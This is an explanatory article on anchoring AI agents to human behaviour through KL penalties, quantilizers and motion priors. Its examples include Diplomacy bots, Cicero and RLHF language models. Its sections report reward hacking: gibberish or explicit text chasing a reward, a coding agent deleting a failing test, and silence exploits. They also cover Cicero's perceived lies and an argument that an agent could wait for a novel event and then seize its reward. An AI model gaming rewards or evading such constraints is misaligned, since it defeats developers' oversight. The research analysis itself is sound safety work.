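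The problem appears when an agent must coordinate with others, as in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and in driving. Having more than two players isn't enough to cause it. Self-play without human data produced a superhuman agent for six-player poker, possibly because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

### How piKL works

piKL, the method that Jacob and colleagues built for Diplomacy, applies the anchored objective to every player at the table at once. That makes the problem circular, since each player's best policy depends on everyone else's. piKL solves it by repetition, separately for each turn of the game.

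1. A network trained on human games lists up to 30 likely actions for each player. It also gives each action's anchor probability, τ(a).
2. Every player draws one action from its current policy.
3. For each of a player's candidate actions, the program estimates the reward that the action would have earned against the actions the others just drew. It averages this estimate with those from earlier rounds. The average is Q(a).
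4. Every player's policy changes to

   policy probability ∝ exp((Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ))

5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times. The average of a player's policies over all the rounds is the final prediction of what that player will do.

The number κ (kappa) shrinks toward zero over the rounds. It keeps the policies spread out early, when Q is based on only a few samples. Once κ is negligible, the formula becomes τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), the same as for a single decision, except that Q now reflects what the other anchored players tend to do.

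In the example of the two drivers, a large enough λ selects the human convention. Suppose that people on their road keep left nine times in ten, and that each driver scores 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. If both drivers have λ = 1, the only stable outcome is that each keeps left about 96% of the time. At λ = 0.1 there are two stable outcomes, one with both drivers almost always on the left and one with both almost always on the right. The second is stable because the penalty for always keeping right is only 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.23, while a driver who switched sides alone would lose almost a full point. It disappears when λ rises above about 0.18.

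So a weak anchor on everyone doesn't guarantee the human convention, though a search that begins near human play is likely to find it. A strong anchor does guarantee it in this example, but also limits how well the agent can play.

### Strength and human likeness together

Jacob and colleagues found that an agent can get stronger without becoming less like a person when the anchor is fairly strong. In chess and Go, they gave their human-anchored search 50 simulations per move and varied how closely it had to follow the human-trained network.

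| Moves to predict | Network alone | Best anchored search | Weakest anchor tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, players rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, players rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains in prediction are small but well outside the error margin of about 0.1 points. The gains in strength are much larger. The anchored search won more than 85% of its games against the network alone in both chess and Go, and some settings won over 90% while still predicting human moves better than the network did. Strong players plan, so a little planning evidently brings an imitator closer to their play. Prediction improved more for higher-rated chess players, which fits this explanation. With a weak anchor, the search chooses more moves that people wouldn't make, and its accuracy drops below that of the network alone.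 The researchers didn't test these chess and Go agents against people.

In Diplomacy, piKL at λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitator. At λ = 0.001, it beat search without the penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. Unlike in chess and Go, piKL didn't clearly predict people better than imitation alone.

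Most of piKL's improvement over imitation came from search rather than from the penalty. In a pool of eight different agents, piKL averaged 32.9%, a similar search with no penalty averaged 31.3%, and imitation alone averaged 7.9%. The gap between the two searches is little more than the 0.7-point error margin on each. The search without the penalty still used human-trained networks and chose from a human-trained list of moves.

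### Modeling others at one lambda and playing at another

With a single λ, piKL models every player, including the agent itself, as equally attached to human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their method, DiL-piKL (for "distributional lambda"), gives every player a range of λ values. In each round of the search, each player draws a λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all equally likely, and then draws an action from the policy for that λ. This models a mixed population in which some players follow human habits closely and others mostly play to win. The agent itself then plays at λ = 0.0001.

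A Diplomacy score lies between 0 and 1. For an action that people take one time in a million, the penalty before multiplying by λ is up to 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is 1.38, more than any possible score, so a player with that λ would essentially never choose the action. At λ = 0.0001 the penalty is 0.0014, so the action is worth taking if it adds more than 0.14 percentage points to the expected score. The agent's own penalty is therefore very weak. It stays compatible with people mostly because it expects the other players to act like people, and following the human convention scores higher if they do.

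The same happens in the road example if the agent acts at λ = 0.1 but models the other driver at λ = 1. Even if the agent always kept right, it would predict that the other driver keeps left 77% of the time. Keeping right is then a bad choice, so the unusual equilibrium disappears.

On the first turn, the agent uses a higher λ (0.01) for itself and draws the other players' λ values from a higher range. This makes its openings more varied and more human-like.

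Two simpler approaches are extreme cases of the same scheme. If every player has a very large λ, the agent imitates humans. If the other players have a very large λ and the agent's is zero, the agent plays a best response, the policy that would score highest if every opponent were a behavioral clone.

As in chess and Go, imitation falls short here because a clone lacks the planning of the skilled players it copies. An agent trained to best-respond to a clone avoids blunders itself but relies on the clone's. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that people are less likely than a clone to choose very bad actions, so such an agent learns to expect mistakes that people won't make. It also misjudges positions. A stalemate line, for instance, is a defensive arrangement that holds only if the defender gives the right orders every turn. A clone will eventually give a wrong order, so training against clones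 makes the line look much weaker than it is. In DiL-piKL, the modeled players keep human habits but rarely make obviously terrible moves, because the factor exp(Q/λ) shrinks the probability of those moves.

### The Diplodocus tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues built Diplodocus by keeping DORA's training loop but replacing its search with DiL-piKL, using a human anchor that stayed fixed throughout training. They trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low among players with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High among players with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1.

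They then ran a 200-game tournament of no-press Diplomacy with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one bot, and each of four bots played 50 games. The players were anonymous to one another and knew that one of the seven was a bot, but not which. To discourage collusion, the researchers paid them by the hour, not by results. The ranking covers the 43 participants, including bots, who played at least five games.

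| Participant | Rank | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot, a best response to imitation | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Each ± is one standard error, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins are large. They write that the results don't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, and don't by themselves clearly separate it from BRBot. The results do support the claim that Diplodocus plays at least at expert level within this group. The contractor who ran the games ended many of the first 80 or so too early, against instructions.

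Diplodocus's advantage over BRBot is clearer in games among programs, where the researchers could run far more games. In a varied population of agents, the two Diplodocus versions scored 29% and 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%, each with a standard error of 1 point.

DORA scored 13% in the human tournament, close to the 14.3% that each of seven equal players would average, so it was about average among people. That is still a striking drop from the two-player game, where it beat top players.

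Three expert players also judged the bots' games without knowing which bot was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to work with. They disagreed about which version, and one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak" while another called it "exceptional." Their complaints about DORA were more consistent. One noted that it seemed to expect players to act in their own interest and didn't allow for grudges. The same expert criticized BRBot for signaling friendship to every power at once, which made the signals meaningless.

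### Why a human start isn't enough

A simpler alternative is to start self-play from human-trained weights, without a penalty for departing from human play. Bakhtin and colleagues tested this with DNVI, which uses essentially DORA's training method but starts from networks trained on human games. As training went on, its policy moved away from human play. DNVI predicted human orders much less well than Diplodocus-High and scored much worse against six human-like agents. All the agents used the same search when they played, so the difference comes from training.

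In the varied population, DNVI scored 15%, barely above DORA's 13%. DNVI-NPU, a version that kept a human-trained network as the source of candidate moves throughout training, scored 20%. Diplodocus, with a lasting penalty, scored 28% to 29%. In this game, the human start alone helped little, and the benefit came from keeping a human constraint in place while the agent learned.

An earlier Diplomacy agent by Paquette and colleagues showed a similar pattern. It was first trained on human games, and reinforcement learning then improved its results in games with other self-play agents but worsened them in games with agents that imitate people.

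The argument from many equilibria leads us to expect this. Weights trained on human behavior start the agent near a human equilibrium, but the reward doesn't keep it there. Two copies of the agent can drift together toward a new way of coordinating without either losing reward.

### Cicero and negotiation in English

Language is the clearest example of a convention. An agent that learned to talk only with copies of itself would have no reason to end up speaking English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) built Cicero to play the full game, in which players negotiate privately before each turn.

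Cicero combines a language model with a planner. The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned it on human Diplomacy messages from a collection of about 12.9 million. The planner, which is based on piKL, chooses Cicero's orders and predicts the other players' orders. It gives the language model an "intent", a set of planned orders for Cicero and the player it is writing to, and the model writes a message that fits. Other programs then filter out messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much.

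Cicero's planner uses human data through an anchor that depends on the conversation. If England promises to withdraw a fleet, the anchor shifts toward what people usually do after such an exchange. piKL then checks whether keeping the promise would serve England. Cicero has no separate step for detecting lies during a game, and relies on weighing what people usually do against what would serve the player. Like Diplodocus, it uses a smaller λ when choosing its own orders (0.003) than when predicting those of others.

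Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. The researchers didn't tell players that a particular game included a bot, and no message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed.

The result doesn't show how much the conversation contributed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) began by testing this in games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. The best kind of messaging added an expected 0.2 supply centers compared with sending random messages from old games (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Tactics apparently accounted for most of Cicero's strength, at least against copies of itself.

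They then ran 24 games with people, who knew they would face a computer. Cicero won 20, but copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games at equal skill. For each of the seven powers, Cicero also finished with more centers on average than people did, though by only 0.2 for Italy.

By the end of a game, players could usually pick out the bots. They perceived 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, though according to an automated and rather error-prone detector, Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did. When Cicero suggested an order that a person hadn't already planned, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people.

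## The case for anchoring as a brake on flawed rewards

An anchor can also help an agent that works alone and has no conventions to learn. Most rewards are reliable only for familiar behavior. Developers learn a reward from examples, or check a hand-written one against them, and the examples usually come from people or from a model of people. Nobody knows how good the reward is for behavior very unlike the examples. Some of that behavior will score too high, and an agent that searches hard for high scores will tend to find it. Holding the agent near human behavior keeps it where the developers have some reason to trust the reward.

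### Melodies and molecules

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) was an early use of the penalty on a network that writes sequences. The researchers trained a small network to predict the next note in 30,000 melodies. The tunes it wrote wandered, and 63% of its notes belonged to stretches that repeated one note too often. They then wrote a reward, which they described as incomplete, from a textbook's rules of composition, such as staying in key and repeating motifs. They trained the network further on this reward, with a frozen copy of the original as the anchor.

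The repetition almost vanished, and the share of notes that belonged to a motif rose from 6% to between 69% and 76%, depending on the algorithm. Listeners found the anchored networks' tunes more pleasing than the original's. Another copy started from the same weights but trained on the rules alone. After training, the original network gave that copy's notes a typical probability of about 0.026, roughly what a random choice among the 38 possible actions would get. By that measure, the copy had lost the human-like behavior it started with, as the Diplomacy agent DNVI did.

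The second test was on molecules, written as strings of characters. The reward favored strings that describe a real molecule and have properties useful in a drug, including how readily the molecule dissolves in an oily solvent rather than in water. The model learned to exploit this reward in two ways. It wrote the one-letter molecule N (ammonia) again and again, and it wrote long chains of carbon (CCCCC and so on), which get an unrealistically high solubility score. The researchers patched the reward with penalties for strings that were shorter, or had longer runs of carbon, than any in the training data.

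Even after the patch, the anchored network generated simpler molecules than the original, and their average drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues point out that carbon is very common in the training data, so the original network already gives it a high probability. Anchoring does little to prevent exploits built from parts that the original network already uses often.

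### Language models

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the penalty to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). People chose the best of four continuations of a passage, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then trained the language model on the anchored objective, using the reward model's score as the reward and the original model as the anchor.

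The penalty served to keep the output varied and the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. It also helped define the task, because the labelers judged only style and the researchers relied on the anchor to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model without the penalty, using a reward from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to estimate how positive a text is. Given a prompt about a woman's love for a man who had given her a great deal, the model continued with strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier had learned from real reviews, so it had not been trained to give low scores to meaningless strings of cheerful words. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output also produced gibberish, so the anchor does more than preserve variety.

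Training runs with the same λ sometimes ended at quite different distances from the anchor, so for the style tasks the researchers adjusted λ during training to reach a chosen KL. They used 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing, over continuations of 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). With 5,000 human comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model to the original in 86% of cases for descriptive writing and 88% for cheerful writing.

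Summarizing went less well. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Copied sentences are usually true, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect some labelers checked for copying because it was quick. Labelers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts, which the researchers found worrying. An anchor doesn't help much with this flaw because the original model already showed the same behavior.

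They also introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced nonsense, but the bug flipped the sign of the penalty too, so the model pursued the worst-rated text while staying close to natural language. The instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until training had finished. They describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output." Staying close to human writing kept the output fluent but didn't stop it from being bad.

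Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to summarizing with better-supervised labelers. They anchored to a model trained on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. To test the effect of optimizing harder against a reward model, they trained several policies against the same reward model, each with a different value of λ. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

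One policy reached a KL of 250 from its anchor. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics opens "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with a crude demand for a policy change. Its summary of a complaint about a coworker who watches Netflix all day uses the same odd vocabulary and ends much the same way. The researchers note that these summaries still give the rough gist of the posts, so the reward model still measured relevance, but it also rewarded a strange style that no person would write.

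The well-anchored models did much better. Labelers preferred summaries from one with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times its size that only imitated human summaries. So the anchor didn't limit the model to the quality of the writing it was anchored to. It is less clear how much the penalty helped, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that in practice it often does little more than stopping training early would.

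### The reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the penalty does more than restrain reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, the best policy writes the highest-scoring text every time, or picks among several if they tie. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, and nobody wants a language model that only ever writes one text, however good it is.

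Bayesian inference revises beliefs by multiplying the starting probability of each possibility (the prior) by how strongly the evidence supports it, then rescaling the results to sum to 1 (the posterior). The solution of the anchored objective has exactly this form, with the anchor's probabilities as the prior and exp(reward / λ) as the strength of the evidence. An anchored agent therefore imitates a posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof and notes that it is also the standard justification for variational inference, a common way to approximate posteriors.

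On this reading, λ reflects how much the developers trust the reward. In the worked example with the discovery and the exploit, the reward for each rare action was 2 higher than for the ordinary one. At λ = 1, that multiplies the rare action's odds against the ordinary action by e², or about 7, which is far too little to overcome prior odds of 998 to 1. At λ = 0.2, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a similar range, from a modest update under a strong penalty to treating the reward as "absolute truth." A doubtful reward should count as weak evidence, which is a principled reason for a large λ.

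The Bayesian reading doesn't account for flawed rewards. Bayes' rule gives sensible answers only if the strength of the evidence is right, and exp(reward / λ) gives a mistaken high score as much weight as a deserved one. Korbak and colleagues make failures easier to diagnose by separating the choice of a target distribution from the process of reaching it. A bad reward model makes the target itself wrong. Ziegler and colleagues found that training can also fall short of the target. They computed the ideal policy for a known reward, and after two million training texts their models were still well short of it, though more training closed most of the gap.

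Korbak and colleagues also argue that the method works because it stays close to a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Maximizing reward without the penalty leads to degenerate results, while a related method that approaches a similar target without being equivalent to reinforcement learning gets comparable results. They concede that their view offers little help in choosing λ. It also doesn't yet explain why reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL in other researchers' experiments.

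### Quantilizers

A KL penalty discourages unusual actions, but a high enough reward can outweigh it. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule with a hard limit instead. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Taylor's rule, called a quantilizer, chooses an action as follows.

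1. Start from a base distribution, such as a model of what people do.
2. Rank the actions by proxy reward.
3. Keep the best-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability.
4. Pick one of them at random, in the same proportions as in the base distribution.

With q = 0.1, the agent samples from the 10% of human behavior that the proxy scores highest. With q = 1, it imitates people, and as q approaches zero, it takes the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

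The limit on harm follows from step 4. Keeping a fraction q of the probability and rescaling it to 1 multiplies the probability of each kept action by 1/q. (An action on the boundary gets less than that, and the rest get zero.) So for every action a,

quantilizer's probability of a ≤ people's probability of a / q

Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

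expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of people / q

If people cause an average harm of 0.000001 per decision and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's average harm is at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or 0.0001. It reaches that limit when every harmful action is in the top 1% by proxy reward. The limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or what is wrong with the proxy.

The factor 1/q applies to good actions as well. The table shows quantilizers in the earlier example, where people take the discovery and the exploit each one time in a thousand. The last column gives the cap on harm in any task where people's average harm is 0.000001.

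| q | Ordinary action | Discovery | Exploit | Cap on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.0001 |
| 0.002 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.0005 |

A smaller q makes new actions more likely and raises the cap on expected harm at the same rate. The tradeoff is much worse for rarer discoveries. If people would take some brilliant action one time in a billion, an agent needs a q of at most 0.000000002 to take it half the time. The cap on expected harm is then 500, which rules nothing out if a harm of 1 stands for the worst possible disaster.

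A KL limit restricts rare actions much less tightly than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL of at most 4.6 nats (the natural logarithm of 100) from its base distribution. If people take an action one time in a million, a different policy with the same KL of 4.6 nats could take it about 38% of the time, while the quantilizer could take it at most 0.01% of the time.

An easy way to build something close to a quantilizer from a language model is to draw N answers from the base model and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. An answer must be drawn to be chosen, and the chance of drawing it in N tries is at most N times its base probability, so N replaces 1/q in the bound. Stiennon and colleagues used this method to compare different measures of summary quality.

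The bound depends on how harmful the base distribution is. *When to use quantilization*, by Ryan Carey, explains why human behavior might be a good base distribution. People who write a reward may forget to include some failures, but they probably won't omit mistakes they often make themselves, so human demonstrations may cover what the reward leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) presents Taylor's proof that a quantilizer has the best worst-case guarantee when the proxy errs mainly by overrating actions. A strategy that ever takes an action people never take has no guarantee, because the human record contains no information about that action.

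Carey adds that the guarantee fails if the proxy can also underrate actions without limit. Large benefits that the proxy misses can then cancel large harms in the human average, so a good average no longer means that people did little harm. In that case, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

The cap applies to one choice, so over 1,000 decisions a cap of 0.0001 on each adds up to 0.1. The problem is worse if the harm comes from a combination of steps, because an agent that quantilizes each of ten steps at q = 0.1 can make some ten-step sequences 10 billion times as likely as they are in human behavior. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but there are far more plans than steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to decisions with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, so computation isn't the main obstacle.

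Carey tested quantilizers on three simple tasks with deliberately bad proxies. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop along without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward, so ordinary reinforcement learning made it lean and fall over. In a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on the true aim in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only on the hopping robot, with q = 0.01. That setting leaves about 38 of the 3,835 recorded attempts to learn from. Strong selection leaves few demonstrations, which may partly explain why quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

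### Recorded motion as an anchor

Simulated bodies can score well in strange ways. Carey lists creatures evolved for speed that grew long legs and fell over, and simulated swimmers that gained energy from errors in the physics. In 2017, Nicolas Heess and colleagues at DeepMind rewarded simulated bodies mainly for moving forward over obstacle courses. The bodies learned to run and jump, but the humanoid had an odd gait, with flailing arms. An odd gait does no damage in a simulator, but on a real robot it can overload the motors or fail because it relied on something the simulator got wrong.

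Designers can add penalties for each bad habit, but tuning them is slow. Peng and colleagues' *AMP* (2021), short for Adversarial Motion Priors, replaces most of this tuning with recorded movement. A second network, the discriminator, trains to tell short snippets of recorded human motion from snippets of the agent's motion. Its target score is +1 for recorded snippets and −1 for the agent's. The agent earns a style reward of

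max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (score − 1)²)

which is 1 for a snippet that passes as recorded and 0 for one with a score of −1. Training maximizes a weighted sum of the style reward and a task reward, such as reaching a target. The weight on style has much the same role as λ.

The discriminator scores only brief transitions between poses, so the agent can combine movements in an order that nobody recorded. It also keeps training as the agent changes, so it can adapt when the agent finds a weakness, unlike the fixed reward models that produced the garbled summaries. But the style reward is still a learned proxy without a guarantee like the quantilizer's, and an agent can earn it by repeating a small subset of the recorded movements.

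Researchers soon applied the method to real robots. In 2022, Alejandro Escontrela and colleagues trained a four-legged robot using a few seconds of motion capture from a German shepherd, and found that this could replace the complicated hand-written rewards such robots usually need. The anchor was a dog's movement, which suits a four-legged body better than a person's would.

The case for using human data is stronger for humanoid robots, because their bodies resemble ours. *ASAP*, a 2025 project by Tairan He and colleagues, first trained a humanoid in simulation to follow human movements adapted to its body. It then used recordings from the real robot to correct for the simulator's errors, since the human data couldn't show how the robot's motors would behave.

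Other work in 2025 did not use the motion data. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, Xialin He and colleagues trained a humanoid in two stages to stand up after a fall. The agent first searched for any way of getting up, with few limits on speed or force. It then learned to perform that motion slowly and smoothly, from varied starting positions and on varied ground. After this training, the real robot could get up from its back or its front, including on snow and sloping grass.

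The first stage was close to unanchored search, and the second used its result as the reference instead of a recording of a person. This was possible because the researchers could specify in advance what would make a motion unsafe for the robot, mainly too much speed and force, and could measure both. Recorded motion is more useful when nobody can write such a list, which is the case for most of what a language model writes.

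## The case against relying on anchors for safety

Some researchers agree that an agent will exploit a flawed reward but doubt that an anchor is a good defense. They think closeness to human behavior is a poor stand-in for safety, and would put more effort into improving the reward and checking what the agent does. OpenAI's accident with the flipped sign is an extreme example, because the model stayed close to human writing while producing the text that people rated worst. The more general objection is that the KL penalty can stay small even when the agent does something people would never do.

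### One expensive choice in a long output

KL divergence adds up over a long output, and a single choice can account for most of the total. If an agent always makes a choice that has a one-in-a-million probability under the anchor, that choice adds 13.8 nats. Averaged over a 3,000-word answer, which has about 4,000 tokens, this is only 0.003 nats per token and is easy to overlook.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug behind it. People may rarely do this, but once the agent has decided to, the commands that carry it out are ordinary and add almost nothing to the KL divergence from the anchor.

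Ziegler and colleagues let a model diverge from its anchor by 10 nats over 24 tokens when training it to write cheerful text. At the same rate, a 4,000-token answer could diverge by about 1,700 nats, enough for 120 choices that the anchor would make only one time in a million. A fixed limit on the total is stricter but hard to set. Even a limit of 10 nats would let the agent make one such choice in about three quarters of its answers, while leaving almost no room for the many small improvements that developers want.

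Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, observed this behavior in a language model. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat, and Mixtral, an openly available base model, wrote the student's. Mixtral also served as the anchor. The reward was a classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each student reply was. An ordinary penalty for divergence from the anchor was either too weak to matter once the agent found a high-scoring strategy or so strong that the agent learned nothing, so the researchers built a hard limit on divergence into the network, set at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token chat.

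With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher tended to get an empty line from the student, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Starting this pattern used many nats, but after a few empty lines the anchor also predicted more of them, so continuing used very few. The agent also used some nats on a one-time switch from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the chat. With a limit of 10 nats, it couldn't ensure silence, but it used nearly all of them moving toward it.

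GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's chats better than the agent's 89% of the time when the agent had a KL budget of 20 nats, and 85% of the time when it had 10. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the chats but kept the budget at 20 nats, a larger share of replies were empty, even though the KL per token fell. They advise developers to watch the total KL.

The argument applies to exploits that add little KL once they have begun. An exploit that needs strange words throughout adds KL with each one, and the garbled summaries that Stiennon and colleagues reported, at a KL of 250, would have far exceeded a budget of 20. A budget therefore blocks long stretches of gibberish, but it protects much less against a single bad decision followed by ordinary behavior, which is a more serious worry for agents that can act.

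### Rewards that are sometimes wildly wrong

The KL penalty averages over everything the agent does, so rare behavior adds little to it. If the agent takes an action 1% of the time and the anchor takes it one time in a million, the penalty is only about 0.08 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can make the penalty useless when a reward is occasionally far too high.

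The proxy reward here is the true value plus an error. If the proxy's scores have a heavy tail under the anchor, meaning that the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, one can construct a policy whose KL divergence from the anchor is as close to zero as you like and whose average proxy reward is as high as you like.

1. Choose a high threshold t, and let p(t) be the probability that the anchor's output scores above it.
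2. Scale up the outputs above t, all by the same factor, until their total probability is c/t, where c is any number smaller than t. Scale down the rest.
3. Each of the scaled-up outputs scores more than t, so the average score rises by at least about (c/t) × t, which is c.
4. The KL is about (c/t) × ln((c/t) / p(t)), which is less than c × ln(1/p(t)) / t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks toward zero as t rises.

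The table applies the recipe with c = 10 to a heavy tail, p(t) = 1/t³, and a light tail, p(t) = e^(−t).

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the bottom row, the agent behaves like the anchor in all but one output in 100,000, and the rare output has an absurdly high score. If the true value has a light tail, its average must approach the anchor's as the KL approaches zero. The proxy then reports enormous progress, and training has achieved nothing. (The "catastrophe" in the title is the loss of all real gain. The theorem doesn't say that the agent ends up worse than the anchor.)

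The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, the KL and the reward are more likely to grow together. They think the failure is likely when developers cap the KL at a fixed value, because an agent at the cap can make its exploits more extreme by giving up quality elsewhere.

They then looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, which means light tails, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with the chat model's average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. Using it 1%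 of the time would mean diverging from the chat model by 13.35 nats and would raise the average reward by about 0.02.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments had to create heavy tails artificially. So the theorem's condition doesn't seem to hold for these models, although nobody can check every possible text.

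Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are also independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a light-tailed proxy that is right on average at every level of true value, but makes errors only on mediocre outputs. The highest scores then go to mediocre outputs that the proxy overrates, so harder selection stops improving the true value. They suspect this kind of dependence explains why heavy optimization makes real language models worse.

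Developers can avoid the heavy-tail problem by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce another flaw. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, for which profit is the right reward and has heavy tails. A cap would remove the agent's incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. This matters for the "grounded" rewards that Silver and Sutton favor, since real-world consequences can be much more extreme than the scores of a reward model.

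### When the anchor is only a model of people

Developers usually anchor an agent to an imitator trained on records of human behavior, because they rarely have the human policy. Staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to people. Suppose people never take some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million. The imitator is excellent, since KL(people, imitator) is only about 0.000001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL of zero from it but an infinite KL from people, because it sometimes takes the action they never take.

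Cohen and colleagues argue that the gap is widest in new situations, where an imitator that reasons well has to be unsure. Their argument uses an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

1. Take any hypothesis about people. There is another that agrees with it in every situation so far but adds a rule: after some event that has never happened, do whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward.
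2. The added rule takes Δ extra bits to write down, so the second hypothesis starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
3. Because the event has never happened, the records can't favor one over the other, and the ratio stays the same.
4. The imitator therefore gives that behavior real probability once the event occurs. An agent that waits for the event and then maximizes reward pays at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, for the rest of its life.

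If the rule took 20 bits, for example, the penalty would be about 14 nats, the same as for a one-in-a-million choice. The penalty is smallest for events that are simple to describe. More data helps extremely slowly, because it only covers the simplest new events. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

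Nobody can build this imitator, so the practical force of the argument depends on whether real networks also give substantial probability to behavior that is rare in human data. The silent teacher is evidence that they do to some extent. Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in as many as one in 22,000 recorded conversations. The anchor evidently gave this simple, odd pattern a higher probability than its frequency in the human record. But the experiment did not involve a strategy for seizing control of the reward, and the researchers say that their base model and training were too weak to test the theory directly.

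Their remedy is a more cautious anchor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-credible model of human behavior gives it. For drivers at an unfamiliar junction, one credible model might put 90% on yielding and 10% on going, while another puts 30% on yielding and 70% on going. The anchor then gives yielding 30% and going 10%, and uses the remaining 60% to ask a person for help. If the true human policy is among the credible models, an agent that stays close to this anchor is at least as close to the human policy.

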